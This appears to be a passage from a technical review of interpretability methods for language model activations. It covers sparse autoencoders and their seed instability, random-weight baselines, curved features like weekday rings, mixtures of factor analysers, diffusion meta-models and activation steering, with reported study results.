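One test adds latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rises if it duplicates something already there. In a comparison of SAEs with 1,536 and 768 latents, 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one, and adding latents of this kind tended to reduce the error. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of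 only about 0.3. Smaller SAEs therefore miss some features, and the error was still falling at the largest size tested.

Larger dictionaries can also move latents further from single factors by combining features that a smaller dictionary keeps separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, but one with nine can have a latent for every combination, such as "blue square". One combined latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones, so the penalty pushes training towards the combination even though colour and shape vary independently.

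To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an earlier SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke down a direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

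The decomposition shows that many latents share parts, but not that these parts are the network's basic units. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and it favours sparse combinations, as does the SAE it was meant to check. Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether basic units exist, and advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

### Networks with random weights

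Because SAEs have so many latents, researchers usually have a language model describe them and test the descriptions. The model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description. In one version of the test, called fuzzing, a model reads texts with certain words marked and uses the description to judge whether those words activate the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

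In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on networks with randomized weights. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which erased what the models had learned. They then trained SAEs on the activations and scored 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. In a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, scores fell nearly to chance.

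The control shows that the high scores come from properties already in the text. A random network still turns the same word into a consistent pattern of activation, so an SAE can find a latent that is active only on "trainers" or "papers", and a language model can describe that latent correctly.

Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differed in how many distinct tokens activated each latent. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these latents still had good descriptions. In random networks, latents at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average description score fails to show what extra SAEs find in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

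Stability across seeds can distinguish the two cases. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred across seeds, although their descriptions could still score highly. An analyst should therefore check both stability and description scores, since neither test can replace the other.

Partly random SAEs are another useful baseline. Korznikov and colleagues left either the decoder directions or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. They then used groups of five latents to predict labelled properties of text. The partly random SAEs did only 3 to 8 per cent worse than fully trained ones. A probe that uses several latents can therefore do well even if the SAE has not learned meaningful directions, because the activations already contain the information.

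Supervised probes trained directly on the activations are a stronger baseline, and outperformed SAE latents in SynthSAEBench and in most of Mueller and colleagues' tests.

### What unreliable features are good for

SAEs are more useful for finding properties that nobody has labelled. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites their use in debugging deployed networks and finding candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. A candidate biomarker doesn't have to appear in every run, because biologists can test it on new samples. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the network uses.

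The results also suggest ways to improve SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to recur across runs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This method requires training several SAEs, but far fewer of the resulting latents depend on a single seed.

Incomplete dictionaries are a more serious problem when researchers want to show that a model lacks a property. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features could help verify that the model will never lie. But if each run misses features that other runs find, failing to find a latent for deception is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent deception. If researchers did find such a latent, they could at least test it.

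### Features that form curves

An SAE treats each feature as a direction with a strength, which describes the days of the week poorly. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, so the natural shape is a circle. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed mainly in the day they mentioned, then applied PCA to the activations. The days formed a ring. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it, and temperatures and ages also lay along smooth curves. The researchers chose the concepts and sentences in advance, so these shapes are evidence about the network, but an unsupervised search did not find them.

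An SAE can represent a ring in two ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture and tiling. In capture, a small group of latents spans the plane that contains the ring. The same latents are active for every day, and only their strengths change. In tiling, each latent covers a short stretch of the ring, such as Tuesday and nearby points.

One study tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 48 planted shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, they used the same latents for unrelated shapes, and with more, they spread each shape over many redundant latents.

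The five types of SAE trained on Llama mostly failed in the second way, using many more latents to reconstruct a curve than its dimensions required. On the curve for calendar years, some latents were active on years with the same last digit, while others tracked the decade. Each of these latents is easy to name, but no single latent tracks the year.

To find latents that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues used a model from physics called the Ising model. Let s_i be 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it isn't. The probability of a pattern of active latents is proportional to

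exp(Σ_i<j J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The h values account for how often each latent is active. Given all the other latents, J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Negative values are useful too. For example, latents for Monday and Thursday may almost never be active together, which is a clue that they cover different parts of one curve.

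In a test on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures, the J values grouped them correctly, but similarity between their decoder directions did not. On a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found another that the researchers describe as uncertainty in scientific measurements. That description is a plausible hypothesis but still needs testing on new text. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

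### Mixtures of factor analysers

Another way to describe a curved shape is as a patchwork of flat pieces. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did this with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a close relative of the Generative Topographic Mapping (GTM). The model assigns each activation x to a region k and then describes it by factor analysis within that region:

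x = μ_k + L_k z + e

Here μ_k is the region's centre, L_k holds its loadings, and z holds a few latent variables specific to the region. The density over all regions is

p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, L_kL_kᵀ + V)

where π_k is the probability of region k, N is a Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance, and V is the noise covariance. As in GTM, each region has a responsibility for each activation.

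Shafran and colleagues fitted each MFA to 100 million activations from either Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B. The MFAs had between about 1,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten latent variables in each region. They chose the starting centres by clustering a sample of the activations, then adjusted all the parameters to increase the likelihood. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres, and others covered a single word in different contexts.

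An MFA's centres can move freely, unlike GTM's, which all lie on one smooth sheet. No shared coordinates connect an MFA's regions, so Shafran and colleagues looked for related regions by measuring the distances between centres. For 670 regions, they used a language model to judge whether each of the three nearest neighbours shared the region's theme. At least one did in 61 per cent of cases, and all three did in 20 per cent. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise lay in a neighbourhood about emotions.

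The axes within a region can be rotated freely, as in ordinary factor analysis. With ten latent variables, the data leave 45 angles undetermined in every region. In the region for the word "National", one axis promoted words such as "League" and "Football" and another promoted "Committee" and "Congress". Rotated axes would fit the activations equally well and could mix sport with politics. Shafran and colleagues accept this and interpret the whole ten-dimensional subspace as a unit. The method can therefore find meaningful regions and subspaces without recovering single factors on single axes.

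They also compared how much of each activation people could interpret. Interpretable parts made up 96 per cent of the parts' total length for the MFA, but only 29 per cent for SAEs. The comparison favours the MFA, which has two parts to judge, the centre and the offset from it. The offset counted as interpretable if nearby activations shared a concept that distant ones lacked, while each SAE latent had to match a description that someone else had generated earlier.

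### What GTM might do with activations

None of these studies fits GTM to a language model's activations, so any prediction of how it would behave there rests on analogy. A single GTM for a whole layer would fail if the layer represents thousands of properties, because GTM is practical only with three or four axes at most. Fitting a GTM to the activations for one concept is more plausible. The MFA results suggest that activations within a region vary mainly in a few directions, as GTM requires, but they don't show that the regions join into one smooth sheet.

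Even a well-fitted sheet could have the wrong axes. A two-axis GTM could bend to follow the bowl of colours, but its axes would run straight across the bowl while hue runs around it, so each axis would mix hue with lightness. For the days of the week, a one-axis GTM would have to cut the ring somewhere. An analyst could avoid the cut by arranging the nodes in a circle, but would first need to know that the feature is circular.

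### A diffusion model of activations

Diffusion models avoid choosing a shape in advance. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained such models on one billion activations from Llama models. In training, they mix a real activation z_0 with Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z_0 + tε

where t is a number between 0 and 1. The network sees the mixture and t, and learns to predict ε − z_0, the direction from the activation towards the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts with pure noise and moves a little against the predicted direction at each step.

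Luo and colleagues' diffusion models generated realistic activations, as measured by the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. For the smaller Llama model, the best diffusion model's activations had a distance of 0.53 from real ones, compared with 1.99 for an SAE's reconstructions and 0.22 between two sets of real activations. The SAE had the easier task because it started from real activations rather than noise.

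A good fit doesn't provide axes, and the noise that generation starts from is a Gaussian with no preferred directions. Luo and colleagues instead examined the individual units inside the diffusion network, which they call meta-neurons. They tested how well a single unit could predict each of 113 yes-or-no properties of text. Meta-neurons did better than SAE latents or the language model's own neurons, and their scores rose with more computing power.

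This result supports the single-axis claim better than a probe that combines many units would. But finding the right unit for each property requires labels, and an analyst without them would have to pick it out from all the others. Larger diffusion networks also have more units to search, which could account for part of the improvement. A unit that predicts a property well may also respond to other things.

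### Changing the activations

An axis can match a label perfectly and still have no effect on the output. Suppose two numbers in an activation both record whether a sentence is in the past tense, but later layers use only the first. A probe could read the tense from either number, but changing the second would not affect the output. Researchers therefore have to change the activation along an axis to find out whether the network uses it.

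Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from an SAE's reconstruction and gave the result to GPT-2 in place of the original activation. Removing stable latents made GPT-2's next-word predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable ones had only a modest effect. Unstable latents activate less often, but the larger number removed more than compensated for this. In this network, the latents that depend most on the seed also affect the output least, at least individually.

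Shafran and colleagues used an existing benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate a property well enough to control the model's answers. Three of its tasks involve a place's continent, language or country, and the fourth involves the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. PCA, SAEs and the MFA derived their axes from unlabelled activations, but the benchmark used labels to choose which axes to change. The last two columns show supervised methods. One selects the network's own neurons, and the other, called DAS, learns new directions from labels.

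| Model and property | PCA | SAE | MFA | Selected neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
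| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The SAEs barely differed from PCA on the geographical properties and did clearly worse on answer position. The MFA beat the SAEs on every task, but Shafran and colleagues had fitted it to the benchmark's own training examples, whereas the SAEs were large and general-purpose. DAS had the best score on six of the eight tasks, so labels still helped.

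In Gemma, the regions' centres alone were enough for the geographical properties, with scores of 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. The score for answer position, however, fell from 80 to 39 without the axes inside the regions. Gemma therefore seems to represent some properties by the region an activation is in, and others by its position within the region.

Researchers can also steer a model by shifting its activations as it generates text. Shafran and colleagues moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre, then had a language model score the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The median score was about twice that of SAE latents in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at one Llama layer where the MFA did poorly. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the unsupervised methods. Prompting gives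 no information about the network's internal axes, but it is the obvious alternative for anyone who only wants to control the output.

Curved features make steering harder. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1, the midpoint between neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, so the straight path between them stays near the ring. The midpoint between Wednesday and Saturday is only 0.22 from the centre, in a region that doesn't correspond to any day. Pushing a single SAE latent too far can also produce an activation that the network would never produce on its own.

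Luo and colleagues used their diffusion model to correct unrealistic activations produced by steering. They mixed each steered activation with an equal share of noise, then used the model to remove the noise, which moved the activation back towards realistic values. For 500 SAE latents, this gave a better combination of fluency and match to the latent's description. Some steering failures may therefore result from unrealistic activations rather than from a wrong description. But they steered only along directions from SAEs and known personality traits, so the results don't show whether changing a meta-neuron would change the property it predicts.
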